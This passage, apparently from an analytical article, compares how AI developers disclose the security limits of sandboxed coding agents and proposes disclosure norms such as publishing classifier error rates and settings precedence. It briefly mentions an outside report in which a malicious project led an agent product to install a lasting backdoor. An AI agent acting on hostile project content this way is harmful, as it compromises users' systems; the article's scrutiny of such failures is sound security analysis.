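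Cursor reported how much less often sandboxed agents stop but gave no error rate for its classifier. It added its list of permitted domains to the manual when users asked, so some of its omissions may be oversights. GitHub states its firewall's limits plainly but describes no case in which the firewall failed. Google documents side effects of Gemini CLI's Windows sandbox, but outside researchers reported the Antigravity failures that Ju571nK collects. In one, a malicious project installed a lasting backdoor, and the failure was initially classified as "intended behavior".

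The disclosures are still selective, though Anthropic's are less so than the others. Companies publish figures on convenience more readily than figures on missed attacks. A customer who judged products by the number of published failures would rank Anthropic's among the worst and reward the developers that disclosed least.

### Anthropic's call for disclosure norms

Shared rules could reduce this penalty, because a company that admits a failure looks less bad if its competitors have to admit theirs. Anthropic calls for "shared benchmarks and disclosure norms", along with common standards for agents' identities and security tests across companies.

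Anthropic calls for disclosure in half a sentence, without specifying what developers should disclose, how soon after a failure, or who would check. For other parts of agent security, it refers readers to a project on agent identity at NIST (the US standards agency), guidance from six government agencies led by Australia's, and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard. Certificates for that standard reveal little about a sandbox.

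It is unclear whether any other developer has responded. OpenAI published its two accounts of Codex in the same month as Anthropic's article, but the timing does not show that either was responding to the other.

Even a simple disclosure norm would be useful. Developers could state the default for each edition of a product, separately from the settings that users may choose, and list everyone and everything that can lift a limit. They could explain which setting wins when the user, the project and the administrator disagree, since that rule determines whether a hardened configuration still applies in a stranger's project. Error rates for classifiers would need to include the number of cases and how the company chose them. Adding a date and version number to each answer would take almost no effort and would let customers see which answers were out of date.
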